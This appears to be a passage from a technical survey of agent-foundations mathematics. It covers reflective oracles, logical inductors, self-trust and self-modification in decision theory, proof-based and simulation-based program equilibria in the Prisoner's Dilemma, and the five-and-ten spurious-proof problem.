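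- If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. For any x other than ½, the rules again require a fixed answer, and neither fixed answer works.
- If x = ½, L outputs 1 with probability ½. This equals the threshold, so the oracle may randomize, and everything is consistent.

Every reflective oracle therefore has to answer this query by a fair coin toss.

### Rounding and storing the answers

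The rules permit either answer at a tie, so always answering 1 seems like a way to avoid random answers, which are a nuisance in software. Compilers do something similar when they pick one of the evaluation orders that C leaves open.

This optimization is unsound for L. L's probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold only because the oracle randomizes. If the oracle always answers 1, L always outputs 0, which makes the oracle's answer false. A C compiler can safely choose either order because the C standard permits both whatever the compiler does, whereas fixing the oracle's answer about L means that answer is no longer permitted. The oracle can always answer 1 about a program that tosses one fair coin and never consults the oracle, because that program's tie doesn't depend on the answer. Its answers about any programs that use this answer must then change to match.

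Storing and reusing an answer is also unsound in general. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same query. Let D be a program that submits the query about L twice and outputs 1 if the two answers differ. With independent calls, D outputs 1 half the time, so the oracle must answer 1 when asked whether that probability exceeds ¼. If D instead reuses the first answer, the two answers never differ, so D always outputs 0 and the oracle's answer about D is false. A permanent store shared by all programs is worse, because after the first query about L it has exactly the same effect as rounding.

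Except at ties, the oracle's answer never varies, so storing it is harmless. But a 1 alone doesn't show whether there was a tie. The rules allow a cautious version of the cache, at least for programs that always finish. Before storing the answer 1 for the query (M, 0.5), this cache also queries (M, 0.51). The oracle answers 1 to the second query only if P(M = 1) is at least 0.51, which guarantees that every future answer to the first query will be 1. This cache never stores the answer about L, but it needs an extra query and fails to store some answers that would be safe, such as those about a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.505.

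### Why such an oracle exists

The proof that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once is easiest to see with L alone. Let x again be the probability that the oracle answers 1 about L. The rules require this probability to be 1 if x is below ½ and 0 if x is above ½, and they allow any value from 0 to 1 if x is exactly ½. Plotted against x, the required value is a horizontal line at height 1 that drops vertically at x = ½ to a horizontal line at height 0. A consistent oracle is a point where this graph meets the diagonal, where the required value equals x, and they meet halfway down the drop. Rounding would keep only the two ends of the drop, so the graph would no longer meet the diagonal.

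Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to an infinite list of numbers. The list gives, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1, and for every program, a supposed probability that it outputs 1. Two sets of conditions connect them:

1. The oracle's answers must follow the rules, given the supposed output probabilities.
2. Each program's output probability must agree with one step of its execution. If the program tosses a coin, for example, its probability is the average over the two states it may be in afterwards. If it queries the oracle, the average uses the oracle's probabilities as weights.

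A list that meets both sets of conditions gives a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem requires the set of acceptable values to be convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members. The interval from 0 to 1 is convex, but the set containing only 0 and 1 isn't. So the proof needs the oracle's freedom to randomize for the same reason that L does.

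### Agents that predict each other

An agent with such an oracle can choose its action with a single query. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which it can do by simulating the world after each action. This probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about E with threshold ½ and performs the action the oracle returns.

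The world that E simulates may contain other agents of the same kind. Two ordinary programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulates the other simulating it. In this model, the simulation of an agent stops at that agent's query.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle obeys its rules on their queries. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. The agents randomize without being told to, because the oracle's answers are random. A player that stored its first answer and reused it in later rounds would lose to any opponent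 that noticed.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so players who use different oracles can fail to coordinate. Suppose two players win if they both show heads or both show tails. One oracle has both players show heads and another has both show tails. If each player uses a different one, they lose, even though both oracles are valid. Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify assuming that all players share one oracle. They find the assumption more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for the parts of a single system.

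Leike and colleagues applied these oracles to an older puzzle about learning. A player who starts with a list of possible opponents, and gives each some probability, learns to predict the actual opponent if the list includes it. But the best response to the opponents on a list is usually a strategy that isn't on it, so players who reason this way aren't on each other's lists. The strategies that programs can compute with a shared reflective oracle form a list that avoids this problem, because it includes the best responses as well as every ordinary computable strategy.

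Wyeth and colleagues apply the same machinery to a shortcut in planning. Many learning systems search a tree of future actions, and reduce the computation this takes by training a model to imitate the search's choices. In the extreme case, an agent doesn't search at all. It predicts its own later actions and takes whichever present action is best given those predictions. This makes sense only if the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers possible, as it is with a reflective oracle. It is less clear whether such an agent ends up behaving as well as one that plans, because Wyeth and colleagues find gaps in the existing argument that it does.

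### What computing an oracle would take

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, even only to within a third, a version of L could calculate the oracle's answer to the query about itself instead of submitting the query. This version uses no randomness, so it always gives the same output and the oracle must answer with a definite 0 or 1. The program could work out which and output the opposite, contradicting the oracle's answer.

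Leike and colleagues show that a program can still approach one particular reflective oracle in the limit. The program lists all queries. At stage k, it assigns provisional answer probabilities to the first k queries, each rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks whether their output so far conflicts with the answers. If there is no conflict, it moves to stage k + 1, where it may adjust the earlier answers slightly. If it finds no way to continue, it goes back and tries other answers. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, so the program returns to it only finitely often, and the answers eventually settle. But nobody can tell from the output whether a given answer has settled, so an agent that acted on provisional answers would have no bound on their error.

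Wyeth and colleagues point out that some other reflective oracles cannot even be approximated in this way, because their answers about programs that never stop can encode arbitrary information.

### Probabilities for one's own beliefs

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called a "loophole" in this theorem. Their theory has a symbol P for the probability that it assigns to its own sentences. P gives probability 1 to everything the theory proves, and it obeys a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

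if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

So the reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not necessarily of their exact values. Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) < ½". If P(G) were below ½, the reasoner would be certain of that, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above ½, it would be certain of that too, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly ½, and the reasoner remains unsure whether P(G) is below ½. An exact version of the principle, with ≤ in place of <, would be unsound because G would produce a contradiction.

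The missing precision also prevents Löb's theorem from applying when □φ means "φ has probability 1". Probabilities of exactly 1 combine like proofs. But if P(φ) = 1, the principle makes the reasoner certain only that P(φ) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. It need not be certain that P(φ) = 1, so the condition □φ → □□φ can fail.

A reasoner of this kind can rely on its own later judgements, but Fallenstein found that it can still put off pressing the button forever, as in the procrastination paradox. Let Bₙ be the sentence "the agent presses the button on day n or later". On day n, the agent waits if P(Bₙ₊₁) is above a threshold tₙ and presses otherwise. To be careful, it raises the threshold every day, from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on. The following argument shows that it never presses the button.

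1. Suppose the agent presses on day n. Then P(Bₙ₊₁) is at most tₙ.
2. Pressing on day n + 2 or later is one way of pressing on day n + 1 or later, so P(Bₙ₊₂) is also at most tₙ, which is less than tₙ₊₁.
3. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain that P(Bₙ₊₂) is less than tₙ₊₁. It is therefore certain that the agent presses on day n + 1.
4. So P(Bₙ₊₁) = 1, which contradicts line 1.

The agent waits every day. P(Bₙ) exceeds every later threshold, so it is 1, and the reasoner is permanently certain of something false. The reflection principle makes the reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs accurate, but not its beliefs about the button. P only has to be consistent, so it can put all its weight on nonstandard models, like those in the earlier button example.

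This reasoner also cannot be run. The proof that P exists is another fixed-point argument, and Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible.

### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that a computer could in principle run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them daily while a slow process proves theorems. The paper treats each probability as a market price. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.7 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents.

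A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit. A strategy is efficient if a program can produce it in polynomial time, and it exploits the prices if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Suppose a program always outputs an even number, but shares in "the next output is even" stay cheap. A trader who noticed the pattern could keep buying those shares and make unlimited profits. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore come to reflect the pattern, often long before anyone proves the individual cases.

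To find such prices, the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and looks for prices at which they can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that these prices exist if each trader's orders change continuously with the price. The market therefore also has to ban sharp thresholds, such as a rule to buy everything at 49 cents and sell everything at 50.

This reasoner assigns prices to sentences about its own prices. For each day n, there is a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is clearly below 80 cents, traders buy, and if it is clearly above, they sell. As n grows, the prices of these sentences approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether the next one will be above or below that.

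The inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Let P_now be its probabilities on day n and P_later its probabilities on some later day f(n). The self-trust theorem is roughly

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If the inductor learned today that it would one day assign φ a probability above 95%, it would assign φ at least 95% now, even if it currently assigns φ a low probability. An agent that acted only on proofs could not rely on its future beliefs in this way.

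Taken literally, however, the formula is false. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below ½". If the later probability turns out to be ½ or more, φ is false, so today's probability for φ given that information should be 0. The actual theorem replaces the sharp condition "P_later(φ) > p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as P_later(φ) goes from p to slightly above it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the present self as having only "limited-precision access" to the later beliefs. The inductor can then trust its later self in general and still expect to do better than it on paradoxical sentences.

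The guarantee holds only as the day n goes to infinity, and only for sequences of sentences that a program can write down efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one could set every probability on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the inductor is reliable on any particular day. They also describe the convergence bounds as poor, say that the algorithm doesn't use its resources efficiently, and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

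Second, the gap that Gödel found in proof systems remains when probability replaces proof. If PA's axioms are true, PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA). For any such sentence, the probability assigned by an inductor that learns from PA's theorems approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor does learn to expect no contradiction among proofs up to any given length, which is what someone running a proof checker needs.

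Third, the theorem connects present beliefs to later beliefs, not to the truth. Present and later beliefs can agree and both be wrong about a false claim that no computation will ever refute, such as "the agent will press the button some day". Self-trust alone therefore doesn't rule out procrastination.

### Agents that would rather not change themselves

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximizes expected utility would want to rewrite itself. In their model, a policy assigns an action to every observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to make particular choices in other situations. Each self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to.

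The agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. A short proof shows that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the problem is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so by fairness the two are equally good.

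Fairness rules out worlds that reward or punish an agent for its code, such as a world that penalizes programs in C++. This excludes all cases in which other programs read the agent's code. The model also has no penalty for thinking time, so a rewrite that makes the same choices in half the time has no value in it. The theorem therefore explains why an agent might leave its goals and decision rule unchanged, but not whether it would accept an ordinary optimization.

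Demski and colleagues also find the first theorem unsatisfying because an agent that fixes every choice in one calculation has no later decisions left to trust. In the other version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice and cannot remember its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the probability that it presses red the other time is above ⅔, red has the higher expected payoff, and it may end up with $5. Such an agent would want to modify itself to always press green.

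The second theorem excludes cases like this by assumption. It requires that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. Given this assumption and fairness, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends almost entirely on the assumption. The agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because of how it decides.

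Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It covers only self-modifications that force one other choice and no further modifications. The proof compares such a modification with simply acting and leaving the other choice to the later self:

1. The modification is worth the same as its harmless twin, given that the later self makes the forced choice anyway. This is a finer version of fairness.
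2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of choices.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best present action, given that the later choice is whatever the search for the best pair would select. This is the assumption of faith in later choices.
4. The later self, deciding alone, would select that same choice. This is a weaker coordination assumption.
5. The agent already knows that its later self decides in this way, so the condition in step 3 adds nothing. The modification is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

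The agent doesn't have to know what its later self will do, so this approach comes closer to Vingean reflection. Step 3 is the weak point because the agent must already expect the later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available one, without knowing which one that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that this requirement almost breaks the rule that an agent cannot predict its successor. The proof also uses probabilities that refer to themselves, without a method for the agent to compute them.

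They see logical induction as the natural place to look for a replacement, but it fits updateless agents badly. These agents act on their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The theorems are for now what they call "mathematical sketches", and they show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do it.

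### Estimates that are open to correction

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu suggest another kind of reasoner that might be able to trust itself, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about that quantity, and returns a best guess that further arguments can change. If none of the arguments connects two quantities, the estimator treats them as independent and estimates the average of their product by multiplying their averages. Mathematicians reason this way informally when they estimate how many twin primes lie below a given number.

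A proof system that verifies itself has to include the statement that it never proves anything false, and one exception refutes that statement. An estimator would need only something like the assumption that, on the information it has, its errors don't lean in either direction. This assumption could be a default, dropped when somebody presents an argument against it. That seems more modest, and closer to how people trust their own judgement. It is still only a suggestion, because Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties that a good heuristic estimator should have, and they knew of no candidate that had all of them.

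## Models of programs that decide by analysing their copies

Some agents predict each other with a reflective oracle, which no program can compute, but ordinary programs have only each other's source text. They can compare it with their own, prove something about it, or run it, and each method makes different optimizations unsafe.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each.

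In a program game, the players submit programs that choose for them. Each program receives the other's source text and then returns C or D. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could score more by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative equilibrium, which Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces back to the 1980s, uses a program now often called CliqueBot:

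```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == source(CliqueBot):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Two CliqueBots cooperate. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot meets defection and scores at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

Any change to the text of one copy ends mutual cooperation. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even an extra comment is enough. The effect of an optimization depends on how the optimized copy gets the text it compares opponents with. If it looks up its own text at run time, each program reads an opponent's text that differs from its own, and both defect. If the optimizer preserved the program's behaviour exactly, the optimized copy still accepts only the old text, like Jones's program that recognises its own text. It therefore cooperates with the original, which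 defects, so the player who optimized gets 0 and the other gets 4.

The players could strip comments and standardize the layout before comparing, but this helps only with changes that the clean-up undoes. A reader that judges what the code does should be less sensitive to its wording. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models as such readers by having them predict whether each of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. Replacing all the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered the accuracy of the best model, o4-mini, only from 87.6% to 84.2%. CliqueBot would reject every renamed copy. But it never mistakes a different program for its own copy, while o4-mini misjudged about one strategy in eight even with the original names.

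### Cooperation based on a proof

FairBot, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues published in 2014, ignores the wording of its opponent and looks for a proof about its behaviour:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to leave both waiting. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them got it right at first. Levine (2026) gives a short proof that they cooperate in *Math for AI Safety*.

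1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Then each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates. So both cooperate, and φ is true.
3. This reasoning uses only the source text of the two programs, so PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. Both searches succeed.

Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle for agents that approve successors, helps here. The code of the two programs makes □φ → φ provable for one particular sentence φ, so φ itself is provable by the theorem. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided PA proves only true statements about what programs return.

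FairBot even cooperates with every rewrite of itself that preserves its behaviour. Since FairBot cooperates with FairBot, the rewritten version also cooperates with FairBot. This computation halts, so PA can prove its result, and FairBot finds a proof that the rewritten version cooperates with it. As long as the search for proofs has no time limit, an optimizer can therefore rewrite FairBot without losing the original's cooperation, which it cannot do with CliqueBot.

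### Why the search budget matters

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Let FairBotₖ consider only proofs of at most k characters, and let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters". If k is too small for any proof, two copies of FairBotₖ both defect. Critch used a bounded version of Löb's theorem to prove that they cooperate for every k above some threshold. Roughly, the theorem is that if the system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k at once, then it proves p(k) for every k above a threshold. Here p(k) is the sentence "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate".

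The derivation follows that of Löb's theorem, but with proof lengths counted in characters. Combining a proof of φ → ψ that is a characters long with a proof of φ that is b characters long gives a proof of ψ of about a + b characters. Going from a proof to a proof that it exists also adds length, and how much depends on how efficiently the system can check its own proofs. The argument has a fixed length because it covers every k at once. Applying it to a particular k mainly adds the characters needed to write k down, and their number grows like the logarithm of k. Since k grows faster than its logarithm, the proof fits within the length limit once k is large enough.

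In most software, cutting a search short loses only the answers beyond the cutoff. Suppose the shortest proof that two copies cooperate takes about 900,000 characters, and each copy has a budget of a million. If an engineer lowers both budgets to 800,000 to save time, neither copy finds a proof and both defect. Lowering only one copy's budget can also make both defect. If that copy no longer finds a proof, it defects, and the other then defects too, because a sound system cannot prove that a defector cooperates.

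The budget also makes FairBot less tolerant of rewrites. A full record of a long proof search may take far more than k characters, so FairBotₖ needs a shorter argument that the rewritten copy cooperates. Critch's general theorem about pairs of different programs requires the system to prove that each program cooperates if a proof of the other's cooperation exists within its budget. It also requires each program to allow a larger budget for opponents with longer code. So an optimizer that makes a program faster but harder to reason about may stop the program's copies from cooperating with it, even though the program still makes the same choices.

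No one knows how large k must be. Levine lists a more general version of this question as an open problem: if □P → P has a proof of k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of P be? A polynomial bound with explicit constants for a standard proof system would help in deriving a budget from the theorem. Levine suggests first computing the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate, using a weak proof system. Without such numbers, an engineer cannot use the theory to determine whether a particular cut in the budget is safe.

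### Swapping cooperation and defection

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues formalized the theory of these bounded programs in Lean. All the programs search for proofs in one system, S, which consists of Peano arithmetic and two extra constants, one for each action. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel checks every theorem, but people still have to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

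Duclaux and colleagues also replace one of Critch's assumptions with a theorem. Critch expected that a system could verify its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to their length. The theorem shows only that, for S, the amount of work is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in that length. This weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs no longer than some power of log k.

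They call the bounded FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image is CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had listed the match between the two as an open problem in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The proof is short:

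1. Take any proof in S and swap the two action constants throughout. The result is another valid proof with the same number of symbols.
2. If two programs swap C and D everywhere in their code, their searches therefore succeed or fail as before, and each program plays the opposite action.
3. This swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so it produces the same match with the players in each other's seats. Whatever DupocBot plays, CupodBot must therefore play the opposite.
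4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because S proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

For the first step to work, the axiom about the two constants must make one of them 0 and the other 1 without specifying which. A programmer would normally write 0 for "cooperate" and 1 for "defect", but this proof would then fail, because swapping 0 and 1 turns the axiom x + 0 = x into the falsehood x + 1 = x.

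The same swap determines how CupodBot plays against its own copy. Two DupocBots defect if the budget is tiny and cooperate if it is large, so two CupodBots cooperate if the budget is tiny and defect if it is large. Cutting the search short improves the result for both CupodBots, so a smaller budget does not consistently help or harm.

Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in an example by Critch, Dennis and Russell. DIMCID is a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If S has a short proof that DIMCID defects, then S can also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because an implication with a false premise is true. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent once k is large enough. This includes a program that always cooperates, with which one would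 expect DIMCID to cooperate.

### Proving that a search failed

The formalization leaves some matches open, all for similar reasons. CupodTrollBot, for example, defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates against DupocBot, because the sentence it tries to prove is false. DupocBot would cooperate in return if it could prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, but for that it has to prove that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

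S can prove such a failure by checking every candidate, but that takes far more than k symbols. A proof that fits the budget would yield another proof, about k symbols long, that no contradiction can be derived in S in about k symbols. Nobody knows whether such short consistency proofs exist. If DupocBot finds a proof within its budget, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, it defects while its opponent cooperates. Lean has checked both conditional results.

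Here it would help to optimize CupodTrollBot, which doesn't need to search for proofs because it could compare two texts instead. Its choice against DupocBot would stay the same, and DupocBot could then prove that choice in a few lines. With a large enough budget, both programs would cooperate.

The same gap affects PrudentBot, a variant of FairBot that defects against programs that always cooperate. It cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent searches for proofs, the second condition requires a proof that the opponent's search fails. The version without a budget handles this by checking that condition in a stronger system, PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. For the bounded version in S, it is not known whether even two copies of PrudentBot cooperate with each other.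 They cooperate if the proofs are short enough and defect otherwise.

### Programs that run each other

Proofs are hard to find when the opponent is something like a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore study programs that run their opponent to see what it does. If two programs simply run each other and copy the answer, neither ever finishes. A program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019 avoids this by sometimes cooperating without looking:

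```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability 0.05, so the chain has 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average. The last run returns C, and every earlier run returns the same answer.

If an optimizer removed the random step, two copies would run each other forever. The step can look wasteful because it gives defectors 4 points once in twenty games and, against a copy, returns the same answer as the rest of the program. Because both branches return C against a copy, an optimizer could also wrongly reduce the whole program to `return "C"`, which any defector can exploit. Against the original program, a defector averages 1.15 points (4 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise), well below the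 3 points for cooperating. Oesterheld shows that with these payoffs, the probability of cooperating without checking the opponent can be as high as ⅔ before defecting scores higher.

Each run must also draw a new random number. If a program saved time by drawing one number and passing it down the chain, every run would make the same choice, so the chain would end at once 5% of the time and never end the other 95%.

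With three players, each program runs the other two with probability 0.95, so each run starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new ones on average. The number of runs then tends to grow exponentially, and the programs may never finish. Cooper and colleagues fix this with a list of random numbers that all the players share. A program's depth is how many numbers come before the first one below 0.05. It gives the programs it runs a shortened list, so their depth is always smaller, and at depth 0 a program answers without running any others.

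These programs finish with probability 1, but they may take a very long time. At depth 20, three players would make 4²⁰ calls, about a trillion, if they repeated every simulation. Storing the results would cut this to 60 different simulations, one for each of the three programs at each smaller depth. The store is sound because these simulations depend only on the shared list, so repeating one gives the same result. The same kind of store was an error for a reflective oracle, whose answers have to vary independently.

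A program that runs its opponent responds identically to any two opponents that behave alike, even if their source code differs, so optimizing the opponent is safe if it preserves behaviour. Oesterheld shows that GroundedFairBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and GroundedFairBot then either copies that move or cooperates without running FairBot. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that GroundedFairBot cooperates, so both programs cooperate. CliqueBot defects against both, and they defect in return.

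Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every cooperative outcome that programs comparing texts can. These results also all concern hand-written code, although Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, found a similar threshold for cooperation in a model whose players are lists of adjustable numbers.

### The five-and-ten problem

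A program can also analyse itself in order to compare its options. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can go wrong in a very easy decision. An agent A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. The world, U, is a program that returns the amount the agent gets:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5

def A():
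    search for a proof, for some numbers x > y, of
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if the search succeeds: return 5
    return 10
```

Suppose a program A chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by searching, up to a time limit, for proofs about the payoff that a program U returns for each choice. Each program can refer to the other's text, for the same reason that quines exist. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". P seems unprovable, because the $10 bill is worth $10. But if the search is long enough, A finds a proof of P and takes the $5 bill.

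1. Suppose P has a proof that the search can reach. The agent then finds a proof of the kind it is looking for and returns 5.
2. So U returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
3. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is also true, as an implication with a false premise.
4. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that P is true if P is provable. By Löb's theorem, it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5 bill.

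Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid and its conclusion is true. "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" holds because the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, and the agent doesn't take the bill because it has proved this sentence. The error is to read the sentence as a prediction of what the $10 bill would be worth.

Stopping at the first suitable proof is a standard way to save time. A route planner can stop as soon as it has proved that one road is shorter than another, because their lengths don't depend on what the planner does next. The agent's proofs, however, are about its own behaviour, so what it does after finding a proof helps determine what is provable.

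Compilers also rely on implications with false premises. If a compiler has proved that a branch never runs, it can delete the branch or replace it with anything. Suppose a compiler assumes that A returns 5, and therefore changes U to return 0 when A returns 10. An agent that reads the new version of U concludes that the $10 bill is worthless and takes the $5 bill. This makes the compiler's assumption correct and its optimization sound. If the compiler had instead assumed that A returns 10 and pruned the branch for the $5 bill, that assumption would have come true.

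The agent above might seem rigged, because it takes the $5 bill whenever it finds a suitable proof and the $10 bill otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that accepts any proof about what both bills are worth and takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 bill, because the proof of the bills' true values is very short. But if someone replaces U with a provably equivalent program that is harder to analyse, that proof gets longer while the spurious ones hardly do, so the shortest proof is now a spurious one. Rewriting the world's code can therefore change the agent's choice, even though every action still leads to the same payoff.

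Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) works out exactly how an agent's choice depends on the order of its search. The agent can look up whether PA proves any given sentence. For each action, it goes down a list of possible payoffs and keeps the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest payoff kept.

Suppose the list for the $10 bill starts with 0 and the list for the $5 bill starts with 5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, every payoff on the $10 list would pass, so the agent would keep 0 for that bill, keep 5 for the other, and take the $5 bill. So if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, then the agent doesn't take it, and PA can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, and the agent takes the $5 bill.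 In an ordinary search for the best option, the order of the candidates affects only the running time.

Outsourcing the proof search doesn't prevent spurious proofs either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give it a valid but spurious proof. The suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's model was harmless in the same position because its proofs compared the values of a fixed function of the action, while these proofs are about implications that the agent's own choice can make true.

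### Remedies and their faults

In the best-known remedy, proposed by Vladimir Nesov, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that it won't take that action. If so, it takes the action immediately, before comparing payoffs. This rule is known as "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proves only true statements, the rule never fires, because firing would make the agent do something that PA had proved it wouldn't do. But the rule still prevents PA from proving that the agent won't take the $10 bill. An optimizer that trusts PA could delete the rule as dead code, and the spurious proofs could then return.

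In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent can get the same protection by starting every list with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. If PA proved that the agent avoids an action, the agent would assign that action the top payoff and take it, even though PA had ruled it out. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best choice in this model. The result doesn't make the rule attractive, because the agent protects itself by limiting what it can know about itself. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

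*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises another objection. Suppose the agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and a brain scan shows that it will picture 5. If it chose 10, it would picture 10, contradicting the scan, so one can prove that the $10 bill would be worth any amount. The agent never had to prove anything directly about its choice, and a reliable prediction of that choice could replace the picture. The objection is weaker against an agent that can look up everything PA proves, because the same two facts also prove that it won't choose 10, which triggers the rule. It is more serious if the agent has limited time and cuts the check short, since it may then find the spurious proof but miss the slightly longer one that triggers the rule.

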